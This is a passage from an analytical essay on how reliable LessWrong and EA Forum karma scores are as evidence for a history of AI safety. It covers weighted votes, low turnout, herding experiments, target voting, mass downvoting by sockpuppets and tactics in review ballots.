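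The simplest precaution for a historian of AI safety is to compare posts on the same subject. One commenter proposed a version of this for the EA Forum, which would rank a post within each of its topics and give it the median of those ranks. A mathematical post on alignment would then be ranked mainly against other alignment posts, and news about a scandal against other news. Topic tags are not entirely reliable, because the forum placed posts tagged "community" lower on its front page and, according to Young, some authors tried to avoid the tag. Even within AI safety, a short essay on whether to work at an AI company has far more potential voters than a proof about how an ideal agent would reason.

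## Whose votes count, and how much

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, the clear favourite among all voters was microCOVID, a project for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. Voters with at least 1,000 karma instead ranked first a draft report on AI timelines, which estimated when AI might transform the world. So a writer who says that "the community" ranked a post first has to say which voters they mean.

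### Readers, voters and members

Many more people read the forums than can vote on them, because voting requires an account. In *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (2024), Sarah Cheng of CEA reported that the EA Forum had 4,500 logged-in users a month and 13,700 over the year to September 2023. About half of the traffic came from people who weren't logged in, so the forum's team estimated the total number of users at 20,000 to 30,000. On LessWrong, about 4,000 people log in during a typical week, and around 40,000 visitors don't. Some of those visitors are probably account holders on a second device, so the gap may be smaller.

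Many account holders take little part. Of the 13,700 people who logged in to the EA Forum that year, 5,700 were active on at least ten days and 4,400 wrote a comment, according to Cheng's breakdown. The breakdown doesn't include the number who voted.

Far fewer users have heavily weighted votes. Around January 2020, 430 LessWrong accounts had more than 1,000 user karma, but only about 150 of them viewed a post in a given month. The Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members in 2021, some of whom were presumably also high-karma LessWrong users.

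LessWrong's voters also change over time, so posts from 2016 and 2019 had largely different voters. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) reports that 60% of voters had first voted within the previous two years. It cautions that this doesn't show their share of the karma, which also depends on how often they voted and how much their votes were worth.

### A score without a denominator

A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* wanted to divide a post's number of voters by its number of viewers. View counts aren't public, so outsiders have only site-wide figures, which are a poor substitute.

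A 2022 post by William MacAskill had more than 500 points from 250 voters. If the forum had 4,500 logged-in users that month, about 6% of them voted on it. The 250 voters are about 2% of 13,700 logged-in users in a year and 1% of 25,000 readers. But if only 1,000 account holders opened the post, a quarter of them voted. Depending on the comparison group, a reader could take the same score as evidence of either broad support or the enthusiasm of a small minority.

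Most users don't vote even when a question is hard to miss. The EA Forum had about 3,600 monthly users when it put the October 2024 debate poll at the top of its front page. The poll received 564 votes, so roughly one in six users took part.

Low turnout would matter less if the voters were a random sample of users, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are. The 2023 survey got 609 valid responses, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities weighted them to match the forum's users more closely on five factors, including how often people visited. For example, if half of all users were men but only 25 of 100 respondents were, each man's answer would count as two and each woman's as two thirds of one. Cheng called the results a best guess, since nobody has official figures on who belongs to the effective altruism community.

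The forums weight votes by karma, so the votes of people who have already written a lot count for more. This is almost the opposite of survey weighting, which gives less weight to over-represented groups. Karma weighting may be a sensible way to choose what goes on the front page, but it is a poor way to estimate average opinion. Someone who has read LessWrong every day for ten years without writing anything still has a vote worth 1 point.

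The wider community also includes people who rarely use the forum. *What are we doing about the EA Forum* reports that 36% of highly engaged respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said the online community was important in getting them involved. The question was about how people got involved, not whether they used the forum, so the answers can't show how voters differ from everyone else. A survey could show this if it included questions about whether people vote and how much karma they have.

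### The argument over weighted votes

The main argument for weighted votes is that established users know what the forum is for. One of LessWrong's developers argued that on most websites, whoever turns up when a post becomes popular decides its score. The top posts in a section of Reddit often have little to do with its subject, because they reached the site's front page and strangers voted on them. Heavier votes for regulars keep a surge of newcomers from doing the same on LessWrong. They also let a regular rescue a good post that five newcomers have each taken a point off, since one strong upvote from someone with 1,000 user karma brings it from −5 to 1.

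In the thread under Howard's poll, Toby Tremlett, who works on the EA Forum, made the related argument that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable because users push bad posts below zero themselves. Tremlett also agreed with the voting results most of the time. The user titotal replied that volunteers moderate Reddit's Excel section, which is about three times as active as the EA Forum. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that the Excel section had to cope with anything like the collapse of FTX. Jason also asked for evidence that heavily weighted votes worked better than slightly weighted ones, and nobody offered any. Tremlett's agreement with the results is weak evidence that the weighting works, since experienced users are likely to share each other's tastes. In titotal's view, high karma mostly shows that someone comments a lot in the forum's usual tone.

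Henry Howard, who ran the poll, worried about a feedback loop. People with popular views get more karma, which strengthens their votes, and they can use those votes to give more karma to people who agree with them. Dissenting posts then sink out of sight, and their authors stop writing.

The commenter Knight Lee described an extreme version. Suppose a group of 67 users and a group of 33 each upvote only their own members. With equal votes, comments from the larger group get about twice as many points. If a vote's strength were proportional to the voter's karma, the larger group's members would soon have votes twice as strong as the smaller group's, and their comments would get four times as many points, then eight times, and so on.

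Lee noted that this doesn't happen in practice, because vote strength rises much more slowly than karma. Suppose members of the larger group have 2,500 user karma each and members of the smaller group have 1,250. Their strong votes are worth 7 and 6 points. If everyone votes strongly, a comment from the larger group gets 469 points and one from the smaller group gets 198, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2. If everyone casts normal votes, which are worth 2 points each in both groups, the ratio stays at 2.

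The effect is much greater when the smaller group consists of new users. If its 33 members have less than 10 user karma each, each of their votes is worth 1 point, and the result is 469 to 33. Weighting therefore matters most in disputes that divide old users from new ones. If a wave of people joined LessWrong with a different view of AI risk, their disagreement would have little effect on the scores.

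The LessWrong user Czynski made a different objection in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), arguing that weighted votes spread the authority of well-known users from what they write to whatever they upvote. Each reader may remember that famous people can be wrong, but they know everyone else sees the same scores, so the opinion of the famous becomes what "everybody knows". The user who believed they had first suggested weighted voting for LessWrong agreed that this was a big downside, but thought it might not outweigh the benefits.

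One reply to *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* set out what Czynski would need to show. Weighting does harm if it hides valuable posts by outsiders or if high-karma users have worse judgement than others, but it does good if people with better judgement tend to earn more karma. Czynski thought most of LessWrong's recent posts were bad, but that doesn't show that weighting does harm, because equal votes might have favoured even worse ones. Another user asked for a few excellent posts by little-known writers that had scored strangely low, and the thread contains no such list.

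Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about the EA Forum. Equal voting would help only if some valuable posts with low scores would have scored well under it, and Nanda guessed that there were few such posts. The forums' teams could check by recalculating old scores at one point per vote and seeing which posts rose. Outsiders can't calculate these scores, and one EA Forum user has asked for an option to display them.

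Some evidence suggests that newcomers can still gain influence. A defender of weighted votes listed writers who had joined LessWrong, built a reputation and shaped its culture, including the AI researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. We can't tell from the list how many equally good writers gave up. On the EA Forum, one user argued that groupthink was unlikely as long as the people with the most karma disagreed with each other. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is a prominent critic of CEA, had the second-highest karma total.

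Karma also depends on how much time people have to write. One EA Forum user thought it absurd that their vote counted about 3.5 times as much as Jobst Heitzig's, when Heitzig had posted little only because of a busy academic career. Michael Dickens suggested that vote strength should stop rising at 1,000 karma.

### Three voters against nine

Jason was less worried about the vote weights than about how freely people used strong votes. Someone who always votes strongly can have more influence than someone whose strong vote is worth far more but who rarely uses it. Suppose two people each upvote 50 comments. A user with 100 karma who always votes strongly gives out 150 points, while a user with 10,000 karma who votes strongly only once gives out 107.

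Jason then described a comment that received three strong downvotes, of −9, −8 and −7, and nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each. The downvotes total −24 and the upvotes 18, so the comment's score is −6 even though three quarters of the voters upvoted it. In his second example, a comment receives five strong downvotes of −6 and four strong upvotes of 6. Its score is also −6, but the voters are almost evenly split.

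Jason proposed counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong and the rest as normal. The table compares this rule with the actual scores and with equal votes.

| Voters | Current rules | One point per vote | At most a third strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for, 3 against | −6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 for, 5 against | −6 | −1 | −2 |

In the first case, the majority could easily have won by casting strong votes of their own, but they had no reason to, because the site doesn't show voters that they are in the majority. A negative score pushes a post off the front page or hides a comment, and Jason compared this to a vote to end debate, which requires more than a simple majority under most parliamentary rules. Jason therefore also wanted the site to hide a comment only if clearly more people had voted against it than for it.

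These examples are invented, and nobody has published how often real comments end up this way. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter on the forum, described a fairly reasonable comment that came close: its score would have been negative without Laing's own strong upvote. A score of −6 from 12 votes therefore doesn't show that most voters disliked a comment. The risk of misreading a score is greatest for comments with few votes, since two or three strong votes make little difference to a post with 200 voters.

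### The April 2025 poll

Howard asked EA Forum users whether they agreed that "Vote power should scale with karma", and at least 67 people marked a position. Nobody appears to have published an average, but nine of twelve commenters agreed and three disagreed, which suggests that the statement had more supporters than opponents. The average position among those twelve was about a third of the way from neutral to full agreement.

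A dozen people are too few to represent even the poll's other voters. The statement also didn't specify how much vote power should rise. Laing wanted it to rise, but thought the gap between a new user's strong vote and an experienced user's was too large. Guy Raveh marked 44% disagreement, but accepted that users with very little karma could have weaker votes. The two may have been closer to each other than to the people at either end of the poll's scale.

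Bob Jacobs, who disagreed at 90%, expected the poll to favour the existing system because people who disliked it, including Jacobs, had already left or were posting less. The poll also displayed voters' names. According to the EA Forum's announcement of the feature, the first version was anonymous, and one user thought some questions still called for confidential voting. With their names displayed, newcomers might well have hesitated to vote that the forum's most influential users had too much power.

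### How different groups voted in the reviews

LessWrong's annual reviews offer a better way to compare groups, because everyone votes on the same posts in the same weeks. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review. *2018 Review* reports that 59 users voted, which is 14% of the 430 who were eligible but about 40% of the roughly 150 eligible users who visited in a typical month.

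The second review was open to more people. Of its 88 voters, 61 had at least 1,000 karma, and the team published separate results for those 61 and for all 88. The two lists had no major differences in the top ten or in the top forty or fifty.

However, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the 61 experienced users made up 69% of "everyone". The 27 others could have had quite different tastes without changing the overall ranking much. A better test would be to rank the posts by the other 27 users' votes alone, calculated by subtracting the experienced users' total for each post from the overall total.

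The review of 2020 did show a clear difference. The top ten were nearly the same for both groups, except that two posts swapped 10th and 11th place, but microCOVID and the AI timelines report each came first on one list. A user suggested combining the lists by giving experienced users double weight. If A is a post's total from all voters and H its total from high-karma voters, then A − H is the total from everyone else, and the combined score is

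H + (A − H) / 2 = (A + H) / 2

which is simply the average of the two published totals. MicroCOVID still came first. It did so even when a member of LessWrong's team gave experienced users triple weight, so its lead among the other voters must have been more than three times as large as the AI report's lead among experienced users.

Alignment Forum users also put the AI report first, by a wide margin. One commenter thought it natural that experienced users favoured technical AI posts more than the broader community did. MicroCOVID was useful to almost anyone during the pandemic, while the AI report was long and technical. The experienced users' choice is probably more informative for a history of AI safety, but it shows the view of a particular group within LessWrong.

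The Alignment Forum's users also differed from other voters in the 2018 review. A separate ranking of their votes, in the comments on *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, put "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" in the top ten. That post is about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a process with goals of its own. It ranked lower among all voters, even when compared only with other alignment posts.

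Specialists sometimes disagree about a post. "Thoughts on Human Models", a post about the dangers of building AI systems that model people, finished joint 76th in the 2019 review. One commenter considered it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety in five years. Another read its arguments closely and found most of them unconvincing. A low rank for a technical post may therefore reflect doubts among people who understood it, as well as a lack of interest from the rest.

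### Who stays to vote

The forums also influence who becomes an established voter. LessWrong began automatically limiting how often unpopular users can post and comment in 2023, after Yudkowsky's article in *Time* brought many newcomers to the site. As of January 2025, anyone with fewer than 5 points of user karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week. Anyone at −1 or below can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

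These limits on writing also affect votes, because users gain voting strength only by writing things that others upvote. A newcomer whose first comments are downvoted has fewer chances to earn the 10 points needed for a strong vote worth 2. Established users, whose votes count for more, have a large influence on who reaches that threshold.

At first, people with plenty of karma could also face limits if their last twenty posts and comments had done badly. For example, a total of −5 from at least four downvoters restricted a user to one comment a day. The team required several downvoters so that one angry person couldn't silence anyone. But a user complained that a few strong downvotes from someone they were arguing with could be enough, and the moderator who had designed the limits accepted that the safeguard worked badly. Anyone who comments a lot collects a few downvoters, and then a single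 strong vote can trigger a limit. The team later applied these escalating limits only to users with negative karma.

In the same moderator's experience, downvoted newcomers usually wrote comments that were poorly argued, hard to read or needlessly rude, or that rehashed old discussions. The moderator didn't think most of them were being punished for their opinions. The moderator accepted that people were sometimes downvoted for disagreeing with the site's consensus, but the votes alone can't show how often this happened.

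A LessWrong moderator wrote that screening newcomers had become much more demanding now that chatbots were directing people to post on the site. Newcomers whose posts the moderators reject can't earn karma from them, so any votes they cast carry very little weight. A surge in people wanting to write for LessWrong may therefore barely affect its scores.

The EA Forum relies partly on volunteers to approve new accounts. Cheng wrote in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* that the site had no official weekend cover, so some newcomers waited several days. By the time Cheng left CEA in 2026, the forum's leadership had become less confident that users could maintain its standards. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Cheng no longer trusted the community to correct itself and wanted to adopt LessWrong's system for rejecting posts. Cheng expected fewer people to post as a result, at least at first,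 but preferred a smaller and healthier forum. If the EA Forum adopts the system, its future scores will come from a more carefully selected group than its 2022 scores did, even if the strength of each vote stays the same.

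## Herding and strategic voting

Forty upvotes are forty independent judgements only if each voter ignored how the others voted. But readers of all three forums can see a post's score before they vote, and some follow it, which is herding. Others vote strategically, to move a score towards the number they think it should have, to punish an author or to give their ballot more influence.

### One random vote

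Good posts attract upvotes from both early and late readers, so a high early score followed by a high final score doesn't prove herding. To isolate herding, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, spent five months randomly giving each new comment on a news site similar to Reddit an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and tracked how users then voted.

Comments given a random upvote were 32% more likely than untouched comments to get an upvote from the next viewer, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Random downvotes attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better, and the two effects cancelled out.

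The 25% gain averaged less than one point per comment, because each comment received only about three ratings. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, and according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*, users rated them about 308,000 times.

The effect also varied by subject. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but none on comments about economics, IT, general news or "fun". An argument about AI risk doesn't clearly belong to either group.

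An early upvote could raise a score by changing readers' opinions or by attracting people who upvote most things. The researchers could follow the same users over time, and Taylor (2013) wrote in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they found little evidence that early upvotes attracted such people. They concluded that changes of opinion caused at least part of the effect.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Their program cast a random vote up to an hour after an item appeared and recorded the item's score four days later. With the program's own vote excluded, an upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. A downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37%, while an upvote had no clear effect on the average score.

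So the two experiments found different effects from downvotes. One likely reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, so a comment that loses a point early also loses readers. The site in the 2013 study didn't sort comments by popularity. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who commented on that study for MIT News, suggested another reason, that the site's users might have been unusually positive in general.

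### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much herding increases the role of luck. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the other participants into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

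The most popular songs got a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs, as judged by the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, like a front page sorted by karma. Success became more unequal and harder to predict. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers secretly reversed the popularity figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not stay reversed.

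A historian of LessWrong can see only one outcome for each post. If forum posts behave like these songs, a post with 300 points was very probably better liked from the start than one with 5, but the difference between 40 and 80 could depend a lot on who happened to read each post first.

### Do later voters correct early ones?

It would be reassuring if early accidents washed out as more people voted. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when this happens for average ratings, such as stars on a shopping site. In their model, a person whose own opinion of an item is r sees the current average x and gives the rating

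R = λx + (1 − λ)r

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the person follows the crowd. If people who like the item are just as likely to follow the crowd as people who don't, the average eventually settles at the true mean opinion, μ. Otherwise it settles at

μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − E[λ])

where Cov(λ, r) is the covariance between following the crowd and liking the item, and E[λ] is the average of λ.

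For example, suppose that half the raters think an item deserves 1 and ignore the average. The other half think it deserves 0.5, but give the average 80% of the weight when they choose their ratings. The mean of the raters' own opinions is 0.75, but the average rating settles at about 0.92, however many people take part, because only the less enthusiastic half adjusts its ratings toward the average. Something like this could happen on a forum if experts love a technical post and everyone else assumes they must be right.

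The results are worse if λ also depends on the displayed average. When opinions are polarised, an item can then have two stable ratings far apart, and the first few raters may determine which one it reaches. When Kontalexi and colleagues simulated 10,000 such raters and changed only their order of arrival, the average sometimes settled at one value and sometimes at the other. Karma is a total, not an average, so the model applies better to points per vote than to the score itself. It still suggests that the scores of divisive posts are the least reliable.

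Herding can also be useful. The 2016 study *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* compared people who could see earlier votes on explanations of course material with people who voted independently. In an art course, votes were more concentrated on a few explanations when earlier votes were visible, and the researchers suspected that this helped people find the good ones faster. A forum that wants readers to find good posts may therefore be right to show the score, even if this makes the score a worse record of independent opinions.

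### What carries over to the forums

An early vote probably matters more on LessWrong than it did in the 2013 study. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about that study, pointed out that herding should be stronger on a forum that sorts comments by popularity, as LessWrong did. An early upvote there raises the score readers see and also brings the comment more readers. These two effects are hard to separate afterwards. According to *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), several earlier statistical methods could not correct for both at once.

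Weighted votes add to the problem by giving well-known authors' posts a much bigger initial push than the single point the experimenters added to comments. A post by a LessWrong user with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points before anyone has read it. Since this push isn't random, comparing such posts with newcomers' posts can't separate the effect of herding from that of better writing. The weaker correlation between karma and review results above 150 points is consistent with herding, but also with several other explanations.

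The only experiment on LessWrong itself seems to be a small one that began in February 2012. A user, Grognor, had noticed that many of the highest-scoring articles had a first comment that began with "Upvoted". To test whether such comments caused the high scores, Gwern created a second account and recruited a few other authors (*LW anchoring experiment*). Whenever one of them published a post, they flipped a coin and used the account to comment either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account didn't vote on the post. Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

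The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. One of the eight, by a very popular author, had 120 points, and without it the positive average falls to 33. Differences this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time with that post and 20% without it. Gwern took the result as some evidence for an effect, since a comment's effect would have to be implausibly large to show clearly in only 17 posts. The experiment tested the influence of a comment, not of a score.

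A hostile comment may increase the number of people who respond to a post. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation. If forum readers react in the same way, an early hostile comment could bring a post more attention but less approval.

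### Voting towards a total

An EA Forum user noticed that their own votes depended on a post's current score, and attributed this to herding. Someone replied that they saw no problem with this, because they treated a karma vote as a judgement on whether a post was overrated or underrated. They would not downvote the first user's post at its current score, but might have if the score had been above 60.

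Target voting, in which people vote to move a post's total karma toward what they think it should be, works against herding. In *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, Harth described strongly downvoting a good LessWrong post that would have got a normal upvote at a lower score. In the poll attached to the question, Harth was at first the only person who voted mainly this way. After a long discussion, one participant concluded that most people seemed to want votes to take some account of the total.

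The user jimmy defended voting towards a target score, arguing that a post's score then ends up at the median of what voters think it should be. If everyone instead upvotes whatever they find slightly good, jimmy argued, a widely read but mediocre post gets an enormous score, while a post that half the readers find extremely important doesn't stand out.

Target voting, in which readers upvote a post if its score is below what they think it deserves and downvote it if the score is above, has a benefit and a drawback. Suppose 100 readers with one-point votes all think a post deserves 5 points. It gets 100 if they upvote everything they like, but 5 if they vote towards a target. Now suppose 45 of them think another post deserves 100 points and 55 think it deserves none. It gets 45 points if the admirers upvote it and the rest abstain, but 0 under target voting. Another user objected that target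 voting hides posts that a large minority loves, because it moves the score towards the median of what voters think a post deserves.

The score may not reach the median of the scores readers want, either. If 55 readers wanted the second post to score 100 and 45 wanted it to score 0, the median would be 100, but the score could not rise above 10, because 55 upvotes exceed 45 downvotes by only ten points.

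The most serious objection is that an article's score depends on who arrives first. *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score* gives the example of a bad article with one interesting idea. Twenty readers want to downvote it, five want to upvote it, and twenty think its score should be exactly zero. If each vote is worth one point, the same 45 people can produce very different scores depending on the order in which they vote.

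| Order of voting | Final score |
|---|---|
| Zero-target voters, then everyone else | −15 |
| Downvoters, zero-target voters, upvoters | 5 |
| Upvoters, zero-target voters, downvoters | −20 |
| Everyone else, then zero-target voters | 0 |

A member of LessWrong's team wrote under Harth's question that people can come back and change their votes. The team member sometimes withdrew an upvote from a joke that had 5 points when they upvoted it and had since reached 70. They rarely downvoted anything because its score was too high, but thought it reasonable because a high score keeps a post on the front page longer.

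Target voting pulls extreme scores towards the middle. It probably makes the gap between good and excellent posts too small in some cases, and it keeps mildly bad comments from sinking to −80. It also means that a reader who doesn't vote on a post at 60 may have liked it and thought 60 was enough.

### Mass downvoting

Some people downvote an author regardless of what the author wrote. In the best-documented case, a LessWrong user asked the company that maintained the site to check whether someone was downvoting them in retaliation. A developer found that one account had downvoted more than half of the user's comments, hundreds in total. The next most frequent downvoter had taken off 15 points.

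Kaj_Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, removed the names from the developer's message and published it because the moderators had authority to fight spam but no policy on votes. The developer had suggested asking the account's owner for an explanation, cancelling each downvote with an upvote, compensating the victim with karma, fining the downvoter or banning them. Other users then reported similar treatment, including one who had lost ten points a day for months as somebody worked backwards through everything they had written, downvoting it.

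A few commenters defended the downvoter's right to vote freely, especially since the site already limited everyone's downvotes to four times their user karma. But that limit was generous, and by another commenter's calculation, a person who earned 10 points a month would have 120 after a year, enough for 480 downvotes. On 3 July 2014, LessWrong banned the account Eugine_Nier for mass-downvote harassment.

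Moderators later banned four more accounts, Azathoth123, VoiceOfRa, The_Lion and The_Lion2, which they attributed to the user they had already banned. VoiceOfRa alone had cast over 800 downvotes against three people. Some targets noticed that their comments seldom had more than one suspicious downvote, while comments by the suspected accounts often had about six suspicious upvotes. The downvote limit may explain this, since a new sockpuppet (an extra account that somebody secretly controls) could upvote immediately but had to earn karma before it could downvote.

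By August 2016 the downvotes came in larger groups. Dentin (2016), in *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, reported four comments in one thread at −10 each, apparently because they replied to a user who was regularly downvoted. That user's posts had also dropped below the score at which the site hid them. Dentin gave even odds that the complaint would be hidden within two days, but it now has 54 points.

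On 1 December 2016, LessWrong disabled downvotes. Vaniver (2016), in *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, called this a stopgap until administrators could see who had voted on comments. Users suggested requiring 100 karma to downvote instead of 10. Vaniver replied that even a threshold of 1,000 might leave the banned user with twenty accounts that could still downvote, since nobody yet knew which accounts those were. Others pointed out that sockpuppets could upvote each other past any threshold. The rebuilt site that opened in 2017 had downvotes again.

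These events distorted LessWrong's karma scores from 2014 to 2017 in two ways. Many comments by the targets score at least a point too low, unless somebody later reversed the mass downvotes, and in August 2016 users were still discussing the possibility that the site couldn't undo them. Comments from the months without downvotes score too high, because readers could only upvote or not vote.

The threads also changed. One long-standing user recalled that political debates on LessWrong had begun to end with someone announcing that they had lost hundreds of points overnight and were giving up. The threads are missing the comments that people decided not to write, and these can't be recovered.

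### Voting on the author

Many people can also vote against an author at once without coordinating. In LessWrong's review of posts from 2018, "Affordance Widths" got about −140 points. A LessWrong team member thought the post's central idea was basically true, and wouldn't have been surprised by a somewhat negative total, because other posts were better. But they doubted the total would have been −140 if voters hadn't known who wrote the post, and thought voters had wanted to keep the author out of a planned book of the year's best posts.

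The voters must have felt strongly about this post. Each had 500 points, enough for a vote of at most −31, so a total of −140 required at least five people to use almost all their points on it, or a larger number to use fewer each.

The team member worried that the same thing had happened less visibly elsewhere, and that the review had partly ranked posts by their authors' prestige. The effect of prestige is harder to detect when it helps an author, because people expect a respected researcher's post to do well and its karma total doesn't show how it would have done under another name.

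The −140 score is nearly useless for the history of ideas because it reflects what voters thought of putting a particular person in a book, rather than their view of the post's argument.

### Ballot tactics

The review's quadratic voting created an opportunity that ordinary karma doesn't. Suppose that there are 50 posts and that a vote of strength n uses n² points. A voter who gives 10 to each of five favourites and 0 to the rest uses

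5 × 10² = 500 points.

The voter could instead give each favourite 9 and every other post −1, which uses

5 × 9² + 45 × 1² = 405 + 45 = 450 points.

Each favourite is still 10 votes ahead of the other posts, so the ballot has the same effect on the ranking and leaves 50 points to spend. This works because, for any fixed set of gaps between votes, the sum of the squared votes is smallest when the average vote is zero. The average in the first ballot is 1, and subtracting 1 from every vote brings it to zero.

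A participant in the 2018 review gave this example in the discussion of the results. In the review itself, however, n votes on a post used n(n + 1)/2 points, so the trick saved much less. The first ballot would have used 5 × 55 = 275 points and the second 5 × 45 + 45 × 1 = 270, five fewer.

Few people seem to have lowered their votes strategically. One voter admitted to lowering all their votes by 2 but doubted that anyone else had, and the totals support this, with almost five positive votes for every negative one. Authors had an additional temptation, because they could not vote for their own posts but could improve their rank by voting down everyone else's.

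The team wanted a negative vote to mean that the voter disliked the post. A tactical ballot leaves the ranking unchanged but gives 45 authors a −1 from someone who may have no objection to their work. Participants suggested two changes, either of which would remove the advantage of voting this way: a button that adjusts each ballot to an average of zero, or a limit on how far votes can vary around their average instead of on the total points used.

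### How much a score can move, and who can tell

These kinds of voting matter far more for a comment with a few votes than for a popular post. The table shows their effects on a post with 60 points and a comment with 3. The first two rows use average effects measured on other sites. The figure for the comment with an upvote is based on Muchnik and colleagues, and the other three are based on Glenski and Weninger. A "regular" is a user with 1,000 karma, whose normal vote counts for 2 points and whose strong vote counts for 6.

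| What happens | Post at 60 | Comment at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| An early random upvote influences later voters | about 67 | about 4 |
| An early random downvote influences later voters | about 57 | about 2 |
| A regular who would have upvoted normally strongly downvotes, to lower the total | 52 | −5 |
| A regular gives everything by the author a normal downvote | 58 | 1 |
| Ten new sockpuppets downvote | 50 | −7 |

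None of these five changes would alter a historian's view of the post, but three would transform or nearly erase the comment's apparent reception. The exception for posts is herding that builds up over a long time, as in the music experiment, where two equally good songs could end up far apart in popularity.

The public can see almost none of this from a single score. The old LessWrong displayed the percentage of positive votes beside each score, so users could work out the number of downvotes. If an item has s points and a fraction p of its votes are positive, it has s / (2p − 1) votes in total. A comment with 3 points and 80% positive votes therefore had five votes, one of them a downvote. That calculation doesn't work with weighted votes, and the current site doesn't show the percentage.

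Mass downvoting can still leave a pattern across an author's work, such as a long run of unrelated old comments at −1. An outsider could look for such runs in the public data but could not tell whether one account or several cast the votes. Ballot tactics would appear as an unusual number of −1 votes in the distributions that LessWrong published after the 2018 review. Target voting and herding cannot be detected from a total score.

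Administrators who can see individual votes can detect strategic voting much more easily. The developer who investigated the 2014 case said it was very easy to list an author's downvoters. Users have also proposed automatic checks, such as a daily search for serial voting like the one on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Another proposal was to warn moderators when trusted and untrusted accounts disagreed sharply, for instance if nine of ten trusted voters upvoted a comment and thirty of forty others downvoted it. Even full voting records would not reveal why someone voted, since a person who downvotes twenty posts by one author may hold a grudge or may think each post is bad.

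Strong votes can reveal who cast them. One LessWrong user with a lot of karma pointed out that when a comment's score changes sharply during a conversation between two people, it is fairly obvious who voted. This had made the user reluctant to vote strongly. Someone who recorded a thread's scores every few minutes could spot such changes, but nobody outside the sites has those records for old threads.

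## What comment threads add

Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* has 914 points, but the score doesn't show which of the reply's claims readers accepted. The comments are more informative. One of Christiano's numbered points implied that AI systems could make human alignment research obsolete while still being worse than people at many things, and in the comments he agreed that this claim was incorrect.

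Unlike votes, a thread can record a concession like that, and it can show which claims people disputed, who disputed them and why, and whether the author answered or changed the text. One LessWrong user therefore recommended judging a post and its comments together. The user thought a high score alone was weak evidence that readers believed a post, but much stronger evidence if the thread contained nothing worse than minor criticism. In one case the user had in mind, a comment objecting to a post scored one point higher than the post.

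### Measuring a thread

The comment count that the forums display on every post includes jokes, digressions and the author's own replies. Under *AGI Ruin*, for example, one commenter looked for people to help build a scheme for paying researchers after they had done good work, and another announced a grant for a similar scheme. Neither took a position in these comments on whether AI will kill everyone.

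The number of distinct commenters is usually a better guide to how many people cared. Suppose two threads have 40 comments each. In the first, 24 people write one comment and 8 people write two. In the second, two people write 17 each while they argue, and three others write two each. The first thread has 32 commenters and the second has 5, though even 5 makes the second sound broader than it was. Ecologists have a formula for a similar problem, counting the species in a place where a few are very common. If p₁ is the first person's share of the comments, p₂ the second person's, and so on, the effective number of commenters is

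1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This measure equals the actual number of commenters when everyone writes equally often, and it falls as a few people write a larger share of the comments. It is about 28.6 for the first thread and 2.7 for the second.

Depth is the number of replies in a chain, each answering the one before. A deep chain usually means that a few people kept answering each other, but someone has to read it to know whether they were quarreling or patiently trying to find out where they disagreed.

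Dividing the leading objection's score by the post's score gives a rough idea of how seriously readers took the objection. This ratio tends to be too low, because many people vote on a post without opening the comments. Suppose 300 people upvote a post, 100 of them read the thread, and half of those upvote the leading objection. With one-point votes, the objection gets only a sixth of the post's score, although half the people who read it upvoted it. Posts also start with the author's strong vote and comments with a normal one, which lowers the ratio. Upvotes on an objection are no easier to interpret than upvotes on a post. One LessWrong user said they tended to upvote the other person's comments in a debate as long as they were reasonably well thought out.

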